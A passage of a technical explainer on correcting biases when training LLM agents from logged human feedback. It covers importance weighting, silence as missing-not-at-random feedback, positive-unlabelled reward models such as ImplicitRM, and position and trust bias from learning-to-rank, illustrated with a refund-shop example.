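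Current training methods avoid such weights by correcting less. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, explain the compromises behind several common algorithms. PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio, ignoring that the new policy might not have written the preceding text. GSPO uses the geometric mean of all the ratios. The third option below is the one that Zhang and colleagues propose:

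| Correction | Weight if every ratio is 1.1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 190 million for 200 tokens | Extreme noise |
| Each token alone | 1.1 | Ignores the preceding text |
| All tokens up to the current one | 1.1 for the first, 2.6 for the tenth, 190 million for the last | Still noisy late in a text |
| Geometric mean | 1.1 | Ignores length |

*VESPO* (2026) criticises the geometric mean because it can give texts of different lengths the same weight. If every token has a ratio of 1.1, a 20-token reply should get a weight of 6.7 and a 200-token reply 190 million, but both get 1.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the product of the ratios up to the current token corrects exactly for the preceding text and has a lower variance than the full product.

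*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that single-token ratios often work when the data come from a policy close to the current one, but that training can become unstable or collapse when the data come from a noticeably older policy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) uses a random test to decide which tokens to treat as if the current policy had generated them, and keeps the ratios for the rest. These methods are useful when a model has changed a little since it produced its training data. The difference between models is much larger when a shop wants to evaluate a new model on last year's replies.

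Another approach is to compare sentences by meaning instead of exact wording. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, keep the language model fixed and learn only which prompt to give it for each user. They calculate weights for groups of similar sentences, so a reaction to one sentence also counts as evidence about the others in its group. The log therefore needs to contain only a similar sentence, not the same prompt. In a simulation that generated film descriptions, the method increased performance fivefold.

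*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses a similar method to estimate how often people would prefer one chatbot's answers to its rivals'. It reweights existing human votes so that the answers voted on resemble the new model's answers in meaning, then uses the votes to correct the verdicts of several small AI judges. In one test on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers, its estimate of GPT-4's win rate was off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for a doubly robust estimate and 41.4 for inverse propensity scoring. The test put the older methods at a disadvantage, because the models' token probabilities weren't available and the weights these methods use had to be estimated with a classifier.

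Both approaches assume that people react similarly to texts that are similar under the measure. This may not hold when adding the word "not" changes a message from granting a refund to refusing one.

### Tests on users and agents

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied these estimators to a health coach built on a language model. Seven students used it for several days and rated 280 of 350 replies. To avoid the problem of long texts, Ozolcer and Bae described each reply only by which tool the coach used, if any, and whether the style was concise or detailed. They estimated the propensities of these choices from the log and clipped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. For the ratings, they used a doubly robust estimator that also accounted for how likely users were to rate each reply.

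The apparent advantage of always using a tool over never using one depends on how the researchers combined satisfaction with tool results and engagement. Their combined measure weights the two parts differently depending on a user's health literacy. On that measure, always using a tool scored 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524) and never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). Before the weighting, never using a tool scored higher on both parts, with 0.328 against 0.229 for tool results and engagement, and −0.623 against −0.654 for satisfaction.

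The average also hid large estimated differences between users. For those with low health literacy and high confidence in their abilities, always using tools lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations compared with never using them. Such differences are a good reason to examine groups separately, but the study divided seven students into four groups, so at least one group had only one member. Ozolcer and Bae call the findings early, and they didn't deploy the policies to check the estimates.

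For agents that take many steps, the weights multiply across steps as well as tokens. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, could check their estimates by running the agents in four test environments, which covered question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. In each, they collected logs from one or more models and estimated how other models would do. For most of these other models, they created better and worse versions by replacing between none and all of the actions with random ones.

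The weights of whole task attempts spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The table shows how well each method ranked the policies, as a correlation averaged over six comparisons. A correlation of 1 means the right order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Method | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | −0.61 |
| Self-normalised | 0.48 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Learned simulator | 0.82 |

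The self-normalised result is weaker than it looks, because in long tasks a single attempt had almost all the weight, and some of the positive correlations came from ties caused by numerical rounding. The simulator uses no weights. It learns from the log how the environment responds to actions, and the new agent then acts inside the simulator.

This is promising, but most of the comparisons ranked only five policies, and one interval ran from −0.91 to 1. It is also easier to tell a competent agent from one that acts at random than to choose between two good ones. The environments calculated the rewards, whereas a simulator for the refund shop would have to imitate the clerks. An accurate simulator would therefore approve 60% of wrong refunds, as the clerks do.

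### Fresh data

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by training on reactions to the current policy, as Cursor does when it updates Composer every few hours. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a similar cycle for a model that makes suggestions in conversations, in which developers deploy a policy to some users, learn which suggestions lead to purchases, and deploy an improved version. Such data are *on-policy*, meaning that the policy being trained is the one that produced the log, so every weight is 1.

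Fresh data remove the mismatch between policies, but every bias in the clerks' reactions remains. Weighting doesn't remove these biases either, because it only changes how much each action counts in the average. Both $\hat V_{\text{IPS}}$ and a live test measure the reward a policy would earn, not how often it would be right. Even with perfect propensities and unlimited fresh data, questions would still draw fewer overrides than refunds when a parcel is missing, so the agent would still learn to ask. To correct for this, the shop needs separate evidence about which actions were right, for example from audited cases.

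New logs also lack data on actions the agent has stopped taking. Once it asks about every parcel, the new logs contain only questions, and the shop can no longer tell how clerks would react to a refund. *Iterative Policy Optimization* describes this problem for policies that nearly always act the same way, and suggests collecting data with a more varied policy. But the data then come from a different policy than the one the developer wants to evaluate, so the developer again needs importance weights or a similar correction.

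## Silence and selection bias

Importance weights correct for actions that the old policy seldom took, but they can't supply reactions that operators never gave. Reactions can be very rare. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only about 4% contain feedback. They interviewed 16 users of AI assistants to find out why people give so little.

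Some of the users interviewed stayed silent because they had given up. One accepted poor answers and fixed them by hand because "it's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting". Another, when short of time, copied answers without thinking about feedback. Others could see that something was wrong but couldn't put it into words, and several of the less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback at all. The interviews concentrated on conversations that had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often silent users were content. But a developer who treats every silence as approval will reward some answers that users had to repair themselves.

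### Silence depends on the trainer

Even deliberate silence can mean opposite things. Silence from a dog trainer who gives treats and never scolds shows disapproval, while silence from a boss who only complains shows approval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, call these strategies *reward-focused* and *punishment-focused*. A *balanced* trainer usually reacts to both good and bad actions.

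In their model, the trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$. Trainers who think the action was right stay silent with probability $\mu^+$, and those who think it was wrong stay silent with probability $\mu^-$. Therefore

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

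The table uses an error rate of 5% and silence rates of 10% and 90%, as in one of Loftin and colleagues' simulations. The last column applies Bayes' rule to an agent that is right 80% of the time.

| Trainer | Silent if correct | Silent if wrong | Chance of being correct, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Reward-focused | 14% | 86% | 39% |
| Punishment-focused | 86% | 14% | 96% |

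RLinf's rule counts silence as rejection, which suits a user who gives feedback mainly by rewarding good actions. The refund shop's rule suits a clerk who mainly punishes bad actions, because it counts silence as consent. Applying either rule to the opposite kind of person does harm because it mislabels their silence.

To see which strategies people use, Loftin and colleagues had volunteers train a cartoon dog to chase rats that appeared at the edges of a screen. The volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 227 training sessions, 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 mostly silent. But some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. Among paid online workers training the same dog, 85% of sessions were balanced and 14% reward-focused.

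One algorithm, I-SABL, infers the trainer's strategy during training. Where praise or punishment has made the right move clear, it can compare how often silence followed right and wrong moves, then use those rates to interpret silence elsewhere. It learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. In a simulation, an algorithm that assumed the opposite of the trainer's strategy failed to learn the task in most runs.

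I-SABL assumes that a trainer's strategy stays the same. Most trainers' strategies did, but in about 7% of sessions in the first study, the trainer switched from a reward-focused strategy to a balanced one. One participant began to reward correct moves only at random once the dog had improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) recommends giving less praise as an agent learns, to save the trainer effort. Silence from such a trainer means "wrong" early in training and very little later, so a developer who pools a year of logs would misread some of the silence.

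### Missing at random or not

Let $Y$ be 1 if the operator was satisfied with an action and 0 otherwise, and let $O$ be 1 if the operator reacted. Feedback is *missing at random* if the chance of a reaction depends only on things in the log:

$$P(O=1 \mid x, a, Y) = P(O=1 \mid x, a)$$

If it also depends on $Y$, feedback is *missing not at random*.

Suppose half of the refund requests are large, and clerks are satisfied with 70% of decisions on large requests and 90% on small ones, or 80% overall. They react to 80% of the large requests and 20% of the small ones, whatever they think of the decision. Among decisions with a reaction, satisfaction is 74%, because large requests are over-represented. The log contains the amounts, so the shop can calculate satisfaction separately for large and small requests and average the two, which gives the correct 80%.

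Now suppose clerks instead react to 80% of the decisions they dislike and 20% of those they like. Satisfaction among decisions with a reaction is then 50%. Grouping by amount can't correct this, because whether clerks react depends on whether they like the decision, which is what the shop wants to measure. If the shop discards the silent cases, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls, it will estimate satisfaction at 50%.

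Whether satisfied or dissatisfied people react more often depends on the setting. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) studied 51,062 coin auctions on eBay. About 99% of buyers' ratings were positive, but the paper's first model estimates that only 81.5% of buyers were satisfied. It also estimates that satisfied buyers posted a rating 82% of the time, very dissatisfied buyers 41% and mildly dissatisfied buyers only 1.7%. Buyers and sellers could rate each other, so a mild complaint risked a bad rating in return.

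Unlike eBay ratings, chatbot feedback seems to understate quality. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) describe a deployed system whose feedback suggested a quality of 34%, while the corrected estimate was 83%. The 83% comes from their own earlier publication and isn't a direct measurement. But if they are right about the direction of the bias, adjusting chatbot ratings downwards, as eBay's require, would make the error worse.

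### A signal that needs two things

Many products record only a positive signal. Suppose the clerks can put a star on a decision they like. A star requires the clerk to be satisfied and also to bother, so a missing star may mean either that the clerk disliked the decision or that they didn't bother. Learning from such data is called *learning from positive and unlabelled cases*. If $g(x)$ is the probability that a clerk is satisfied, and $e(x)$ the probability that a satisfied clerk reacts, then

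$$P(\text{star} \mid x) = g(x)\,e(x)$$

Here $x$ includes both the request and the agent's decision. Recommender systems use the same kind of formula for clicks. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a user clicks on an item only if they have been exposed to it and find it relevant.

A developer can go wrong in two ways: by counting every missing star as a failure, or by assuming that all satisfied clerks react equally often. Take equal numbers of claims for damaged goods and missing parcels:

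| | Damaged goods | Missing parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks satisfied | 60% | 80% |
| Satisfied clerks who add a star | 50% | 25% |
| Decisions with a star | 30% | 20% |
| Estimate if silence counts as failure | 30% | 20% |
| Estimate if everyone reacts equally often | 84% | 56% |

The second estimate divides each star rate by the average reaction rate of satisfied clerks, about 36%. The results, 84% for damaged goods and 56% for missing parcels, average to the correct overall level of 70%, but their order is still wrong, because clerks were happier with the decisions on missing parcels.

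The shop doesn't know the true reaction rates. If it did, it could correct the estimates with a simple form of weighting. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) proves that this method gives the right answer on average. With a reaction rate of 25%, each star stands for four satisfied clerks, three of whom stayed silent. The method counts the star as four successes and subtracts three failures, to cancel the three silent cases it wrongly counted as failures.

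### How ImplicitRM works

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM, a method that estimates both rates from the log. Their main example of a signal is a user copying a chatbot's answer. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it.

The method sorts cases into four hidden groups, according to whether the user was satisfied and whether they were inclined to react. Only satisfied users who were inclined to react produce a signal, so a case with a signal certainly belongs to that group. A silent case could belong to any of the other three. ImplicitRM uses two small neural networks, one to estimate satisfaction, $g$, and one to estimate the inclination to react, $e$. Leaving out a small constant in the paper's formulas, it divides each silent case among the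 three groups as follows:

| Hidden group | Share of a silent case | With $g$ = 60% and $e$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, not inclined to react | $g(1-e)/(1-ge)$ | 43% |
| Dissatisfied, inclined to react | $(1-g)e/(1-ge)$ | 29% |
| Dissatisfied, not inclined to react | $(1-g)(1-e)/(1-ge)$ | 29% |

It then trains both networks on these shares as if they were labels. For this silent case, the satisfaction network's label is 43% satisfied and 57% dissatisfied, and the reaction network's label is 29% inclined to react and 71% not. The improved networks produce new shares to use as labels, and the process repeats. At the end, the satisfaction network becomes the reward model. Bekker and colleagues had described a similar alternating method in 2018, with the same formula for the probability that a silent case is a hidden success.

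Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which every answer had a rating. They divided the ratings into good and bad, hid some of the good ones and all of the bad ones, and checked how well each method recovered the ratings. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions explain. A model that always predicts the average scores 0.

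| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: silence counts as failure | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Plain propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain propensity weighting helped little because it was built for data with explicit negative labels, and here it had to treat silence as negative. ImplicitRM had the best $R^2$ on every dataset, though its lead over the best alternative was small. Other methods had lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

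The improvement also carried over to chatbots trained with the reward models. In a standard test of harmful requests, an AI judge rated 84% of one chatbot's answers safe when the chatbot was trained with the naive reward model, 91% with the best alternative and 93% with ImplicitRM.

However, the missing feedback was simulated, and the simulation was easier than real life because a satisfied user's chance of reacting didn't depend on the question or the answer. The test data therefore contained many hidden successes, but not the difference in reaction rates between factual answers and casual conversation that motivated the method. When Wang and colleagues froze the reaction network, $R^2$ on HelpSteer fell from 0.31 to 0.22, which they take as evidence that reaction rates vary between answers. Since they had simulated equal rates for satisfied users, it seems more likely that the frozen network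 had the wrong rate.

### Two explanations for the same stars

Wang and colleagues call ImplicitRM "theoretically unbiased". They prove that its training objective is right on average if the estimated probabilities of the four groups equal the true ones. But the developer can't know how many silent users are satisfied without already knowing the satisfaction rate, which the method is supposed to estimate.

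Suppose clerks star 20% of the decisions on missing parcels. That could mean 80% of clerks are satisfied and 25% of those react, or that 40% are satisfied and 50% of those react, and logging more claims would not show which. Satisfaction could be anywhere from 20%, if every satisfied clerk reacts, to 100%, if only a fifth do. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) makes the same point about medical records. The two probabilities appear in the likelihood only as a product, so a low value of either explains a missing label equally well.

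ImplicitRM's alternating updates don't remove the ambiguity, because the result depends on the starting estimates. If the estimates start at 80% for satisfaction and 25% for the chance that a satisfied case gets feedback, a silent case counts as 75% satisfied. The new satisfaction estimate is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 80%, which is unchanged. If the estimates start at 40% and 50%, a silent case counts as 25% satisfied, and the new satisfaction estimate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 40%, which is also unchanged. If both start at 50%, both end up at about 45%.

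Bekker and colleagues had already warned that a version of this training objective is a biased estimate of the true error, and that a model that always predicts satisfaction gets a perfect score on it. The alternating updates don't necessarily lead to that model, but the objective doesn't rule it out.

The objective does not specify which network measures satisfaction. Both have the same design and receive the same input, and swapping their outputs would fit the log equally well. Wang and colleagues' tests were unlikely to reveal such a mix-up. In their simulation, all satisfied users reacted equally often, so better answers always drew more signals. A network that measured the inclination to react instead of satisfaction could therefore still rank answers well.

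With real users, the confusion would affect what an agent learns. If clerks star 20% of refunds and 20% of questions, a reward model could rate refunds at 80% and questions at 40%, or the reverse, and training would push the agent towards whichever the model rated higher.

### What would settle it

Bekker and colleagues suggest assuming that the reaction rate depends on fewer things than satisfaction does. For instance, whether clerks bother to add a star might depend only on how busy the shift is. Within one shift, a star rate of 30% for damaged goods and 20% for missing parcels would then mean satisfaction is 1.5 times as high for damaged goods. The actual satisfaction rates would still be unknown, since 60% and 40% fit as well as 90% and 60%.

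To determine the level of satisfaction, the shop needs some cases in which the clerk was certainly satisfied. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls this *local certainty*, and it would have to hold in every type of shift. If clerks star 25% of refunds that the warehouse has confirmed as correct, the reaction rate is 25%, and a star rate of 20% on other decisions means clerks were satisfied with 80% of them. But clerks may not bother to star the confirmed refunds, which are obviously correct. If their reaction rate is lower for these refunds than for difficult decisions, the shop will overestimate satisfaction with the difficult ones.

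A developer can also assume a particular mathematical form for the two probabilities. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) explains that if both follow a logistic curve, the data determine the two curves but not which is which. To tell them apart, the developer can also assume that the recorded features have larger coefficients in one curve than in the other. This is mathematically convenient, but there is no obvious reason why clerks' behavior should satisfy it.

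Morandi and Viswanathan instead add rough prior estimates of how often people give a thumbs-up and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. They simulated sparse feedback on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4's scores as the truth. With these priors, their main model's estimate of overall quality was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 22 to 33 points for similar models without them. They argue that a developer can get both priors from the feedback channel without any labels. But the priors help only if the developer knows something about users beyond the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, because ten complaints for every compliment could come from a bad system whose users all react equally often or from a good one whose satisfied users keep quiet.

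A second reporter can supply some of the missing information. Dellarocas and Wood prove that satisfaction and reporting rates can't in general both be identified from eBay ratings, but that they can be if buyers and sellers each either report honestly or stay silent. This works because the two sides' experiences are related. Buyers were more likely to be unhappy in sales where the seller complained, so their silence in those sales helps to show how often unhappy buyers keep quiet. The refund shop could use customers as the second reporter, but customers are unlikely to complain about undeserved refunds, so their reactions would reveal little about the clerks' silence on wrong refunds.

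The most direct solution is to check some silent cases. If 80% of clerks are satisfied and a quarter of those give a star, 75% of the decisions without a star are satisfactory. If 40% are satisfied and half of those give a star, only 25% are. Asking the clerks about 20 randomly chosen decisions without a star would usually distinguish the two explanations.

### When dissatisfied people react too

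ImplicitRM assumes that a dissatisfied user never produces a positive signal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work should allow for misclicks. But people also copy answers they have barely checked, as some of Sharma and colleagues' participants did when short of time. To allow for this, let $d(x)$ be the probability that a dissatisfied user gives a positive signal:

$$P(\text{signal} \mid x) = g(x)\,e(x) + \big(1-g(x)\big)\,d(x)$$

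The share of dissatisfied clerks who add a star is a third unknown. If 25% of satisfied clerks and 5% of dissatisfied ones add a star, a star rate of 20% means that 75% of clerks are satisfied. Assuming that dissatisfied clerks never add stars would give an estimate of 80%.

The error is much larger for approvals. If there are no false positives, every signal comes from a satisfied user, so the satisfaction rate can't be lower than the signal rate. The refund clerks approve 88% of proposals, so ImplicitRM's estimate of the share of good proposals would have to be at least 88%, although only 80% were correct.

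## Position bias and trust in what is shown first

A clerk may leave a decision without a star because they were dissatisfied with it or because they never looked at it. Developers can't tell these cases apart from the star rate, but they usually control the order of items on the screen, which affects where people look. Search engines have the same problem with clicks, and researchers developed the main corrections there.

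*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) simulated clicks that closely matched the logs of the Chinese search engine Baidu. In the simulation, users clicked the first result 42% of the time, the second 16% and the tenth 4%. The first result gets more clicks partly because the search engine puts its best result there and partly because people look there first. A new ranking model trained on these clicks would therefore partly learn to repeat the old ranking.

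### The examination model

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from the assumption that people click a result if they look at it and find it relevant. Let $\theta_k$ be the probability that someone examines position $k$, and $\gamma_d$ the probability that result $d$ is relevant to them. Then

$$P(\text{click} \mid d, k) = \theta_k\,\gamma_d$$

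This is a product of two unknowns, like the star rate. But here one of them depends only on the result's position, which the developer can change.

To correct for position, the developer divides each click by $\theta_k$, the chance that a user examines position $k$. If everyone looks at the top result and 30% click it, its relevance is 30%. If only 20% look at the fifth result and 9% of all users click it, its relevance is 45%, so it should rank above the first. This is propensity weighting again, with the chance of being examined in place of the chance that the policy took an action. The developer doesn't have to interpret missing clicks, because only clicks enter the sum.

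The developer can estimate $\theta_k$ by swapping the first result with the one at position $k$ for a random share of searches. The same result then appears sometimes at the top and sometimes at $k$, and its relevance cancels out:

$$\frac{\theta_k}{\theta_1} = \frac{P(\text{click} \mid d \text{ at } k)}{P(\text{click} \mid d \text{ at } 1)}$$

If users click a result 30% of the time at the top and 6% of the time in fifth place, they examine fifth place one-fifth as often as the top. The developer needs only this ratio, since multiplying every $\theta_k$ by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best. The swaps give some users a worse first result, but the developer needs to swap results for only a small part of the traffic. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) avoids deliberate swaps by using results that different versions of a search engine happened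 to put in different places.

Joachims and colleagues tried the correction on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one at a random position in the first 21, and estimated that users examined the least-viewed positions about 12% as often as the first. They then trained two rankings on about 7,200 clicks, one with the correction and one without, and compared them on live searches by mixing their results into one list. Users favoured the corrected ranking in 95 searches and the uncorrected one in 60, with 102 ties. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, but the test still used clicks to measure success.

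In simulations, the uncorrected method hardly improved with more data, while the corrected one approached the quality of a ranking trained on complete and accurate ratings. With little data the uncorrected method did better, because the weights add noise. Overestimating $\theta_k$ for rarely examined positions did little harm, but underestimating it could do damage. These first experiments used linear ranking functions. Agarwal, Takatsu and colleagues (2019) extended the method to deep networks in *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank*.

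### Trust bias

People also click results that turn out to be irrelevant. Joachims and colleagues prove that such mistakes don't change which ranking comes out best, provided they are equally common at every position. *Trust bias* breaks this condition, because people who trust a search engine are more likely to think a result near the top is relevant, even when its description suggests otherwise.

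Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, use a model with two error rates per position. Someone who examines position $k$ clicks a relevant result with probability $\epsilon_k^+$ and an irrelevant one with probability $\epsilon_k^-$. The chance of a click is then

$$P(\text{click} \mid d, k) = \theta_k\big(\epsilon_k^+\gamma_d + \epsilon_k^-(1-\gamma_d)\big) = \alpha_k\gamma_d + \beta_k$$

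Such a straight-line relation is called *affine*. The term $\beta_k$, which equals $\theta_k\epsilon_k^-$, is the rate at which people click irrelevant results at position $k$. The slope $\alpha_k$ is the extra chance of a click if the result is relevant, which is $\theta_k$ times the gap between $\epsilon_k^+$ and $\epsilon_k^-$. To recover relevance, one subtracts $\beta_k$ and divides by $\alpha_k$:

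$$\hat\gamma_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i - \beta_{k_i}}{\alpha_{k_i}}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and $k_i$ is the position of the result on the $i$-th occasion.

Suppose the refund agent drafts three replies to each customer. It always puts a stock reply at the top, an adapted stock reply in the middle and a freshly written one at the bottom. The clerk judges each draft separately and can mark any number of them as usable.

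| | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the clerk reads the draft | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Good drafts marked, if read | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Bad drafts marked, if read | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| $\alpha$ | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| $\beta$ | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Drafts that are good | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Drafts that the clerk marks | 65% | 34.5% | 24.4% |
| Estimate after dividing by the chance of reading | 65% | 57.5% | 61% |
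| Estimate after subtracting $\beta$ and dividing by $\alpha$ | 40% | 50% | 60% |

Counting marks reverses the true order of the drafts. Correcting only for how likely each draft is to be read still puts the stock reply first, although it is the worst of the three. The affine correction recovers the true figures. It counts a mark at the top as (1 − 0.45) / 0.50, or 1.1, and a missing mark there as −0.9. At the bottom, it counts a mark as 2.8 and a missing mark as only −0.12. A missing mark at the top is strong evidence against the draft because the clerk almost certainly read it and passed it over despite a tendency to trust it.

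Vardasbi and colleagues prove that, in general, no choice of propensities can correct for trust bias. In the example, a kind of draft that was always bad would get 3.75 times as many marks at the top as in the middle (0.45 against 0.12), while one that was always good would get 1.67 times as many (0.95 against 0.57). A fixed weight per position can cancel only one of these ratios, and the developer would need to know how good the drafts were to choose which. In tests with simulated clicks, the affine correction produced rankings closer to the ideal than earlier methods did.

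The correction also applies to approvals. Since $\alpha + \beta$ is the chance of a mark for a good draft and $\beta$ the chance for a bad one, they correspond to the true-approval rate $s$ and the false-approval rate $f$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{P(\text{approved}) - f}{s - f}$$

For the refund clerks, this gives (0.88 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 80%, the true share of correct proposals. But the shop needs to know $s$ and $f$, which are harder to find than $\theta_k$. Randomly swapping drafts that differ in quality shows how marks at one position translate into marks at another, which is enough to rank the drafts. It doesn't show how many drafts are good, because lenient clerks reading bad drafts and strict clerks reading good ones can leave the same marks at every position. Vardasbi and colleagues estimate $s$ and $f$ from the clicks, with an alternating procedure much like ImplicitRM's.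 The shop could measure them more directly using drafts it already knows to be good or bad.

### From search results to agents

A list of options proposed by an agent resembles a page of search results, so people probably favour the first option, though the size of the effect may be quite different. When a clerk can read three short options at a glance, trust in what is shown first would matter more than visibility. Randomising the order, as in the Airbnb trial, balances the effect across options but doesn't measure it.

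A *preselected default*, an option that takes effect unless the operator changes it, reverses the usual effect of not looking. People don't click search results they haven't seen, but a default goes through unread. The same applies to proposals that time out in the refund shop's queue. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a clerk reads a proposal, and $s'$ and $f'$ the approval rates for correct and wrong proposals once read. The proposal goes through with probability

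$$1 - \theta + \theta\big(f' + p\,(s'-f')\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance that it is correct. This is still affine in $p$, with $\alpha = \theta(s'-f')$ and $\beta = 1-\theta+\theta f'$.

Suppose clerks read 80% of the proposals near the front of the queue and 30% of those further back. They approve 95% of the correct proposals they read and 40% of the wrong ones they read.

| | Front of the queue | Back of the queue |
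|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals that go through | 96% | 98.5% |
| Wrong proposals that go through | 52% | 82% |
| All proposals that go through, if 80% are correct | 87% | 95% |

Equally good proposals are therefore approved more often at the back of the queue. If claims about missing parcels tend to end up there, perhaps because the agent has to wait for the carrier's records, the agent will look better at handling them in the log than it is. A shop that applied the correction to the back of the queue using the values for the front would conclude that 98% of the proposals at the back were correct.

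With the right values, the correction gives 80% at both the front and the back of the queue, but approvals at the back contain little information. Even if the shop knew $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exactly, 1,000 outcomes from the back would give an estimate of the share of correct proposals only as precise as one from thoroughly checking 95 proposals. At the front, 1,000 outcomes would be as informative as about 280 checks.

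These applications to option lists, defaults and queues are inferred from search. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's study of planted commands, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. If that reflects fatigue, $f$ depends on an action's place in a sequence. The correction also needs $s$, and the study doesn't show how $s$ changes.

### A limit on these corrections

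Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, asked what kinds of behaviour this whole family of methods could ever correct for. They all give each click or missing click a value that depends on how the item was displayed, then average the values. For a given display, let $v_1$ be the value of a click and $v_0$ the value of a missing click. The average tends towards

$$v_0 + P(\text{click})\,(v_1 - v_0)$$

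For this to equal the item's relevance $\gamma$, whatever $\gamma$ is, the click probability has to be

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{\gamma - v_0}{v_1 - v_0}$$

which is a straight line in $\gamma$, with $\alpha = 1/(v_1-v_0)$ and $\beta = -v_0/(v_1-v_0)$. If people's clicks don't follow a straight line, no choice of values makes the estimate right. More data doesn't help, because the estimate settles on the wrong number. When a system randomises the display, the condition has to hold only on average across displays, but developers often have no control over how the logged options appeared.

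The condition fails when clerks compare the drafts and pick the best one. Suppose they choose each draft with a probability equal to its quality divided by the total quality of all the drafts, a standard model of choice in economics. If the other two drafts have a combined quality of 0.5, a draft of quality 0.25 is chosen 33% of the time, one of quality 0.5 is chosen 50% of the time, and one of quality 1 is chosen 67% of the time. Raising a draft's quality from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore increases its chance of being chosen about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. The slope depends on the quality of the draft that the shop wants to assess. The three-draft example works only because the clerk judges each draft separately, whereas users of many real interfaces pick a single option.

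Influence from other options isn't always a problem. If clerks read from the top and choose the first draft they find usable, the chance that they choose the third is its quality multiplied by the chance that they rejected the first two. That multiplier doesn't depend on the third draft, so the chance of choosing the third draft is still proportional to its quality.

A developer can avoid Oosterhuis's limit by fitting a complete model of how people choose, instead of averaging corrected clicks. Such a *click model* can represent comparisons between drafts. But it has no general guarantee of separating quality from position effects, because several combinations of the two may fit the log equally well.

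### Separating position from quality

Many companies use a click model called a *two-tower model*. One network, the relevance tower, scores an item from its content, and another, the bias tower, scores the circumstances in which it appeared, such as its position. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability:

$$P(\text{click} \mid d, k) = \sigma(b_k + r_d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

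Here $b_k$ is the score for the position and $r_d$ is the score for the item. After training, the developer discards the bias tower and ranks items by $r_d$ alone.

Suppose the refund agent always lists a full refund first and store credit second. Clerks judge each option separately and mark the refund as acceptable 73% of the time and the credit 27%. Position may have no effect, with the refund scoring 1 and the credit −1. Or both options may score 1, and being listed second lowers an option's score by 2. Both explanations predict the same acceptance rates, so the shop can't tell which is right by collecting more logs in the same order. It can find out by listing store credit first on some requests. Clerks will then accept the credit 73% of the time if position explains the whole difference, and 27% of the time if position has no effect.

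*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) builds on earlier work showing that not every option has to appear in every position, as long as swaps link all the positions, directly or through a chain. For example, swaps between the first and second positions and between the second and third also connect the first to the third. In an example from Oosterhuis where a link is missing, two results trade places at the top of a page and two others at the bottom, but none moves between the two halves. Under the examination model, if users always examine the first position, the clicks show the relevance of the upper two results, 0.9 and 0.8. For the lower two, they show only that one is twice as relevant as the other.

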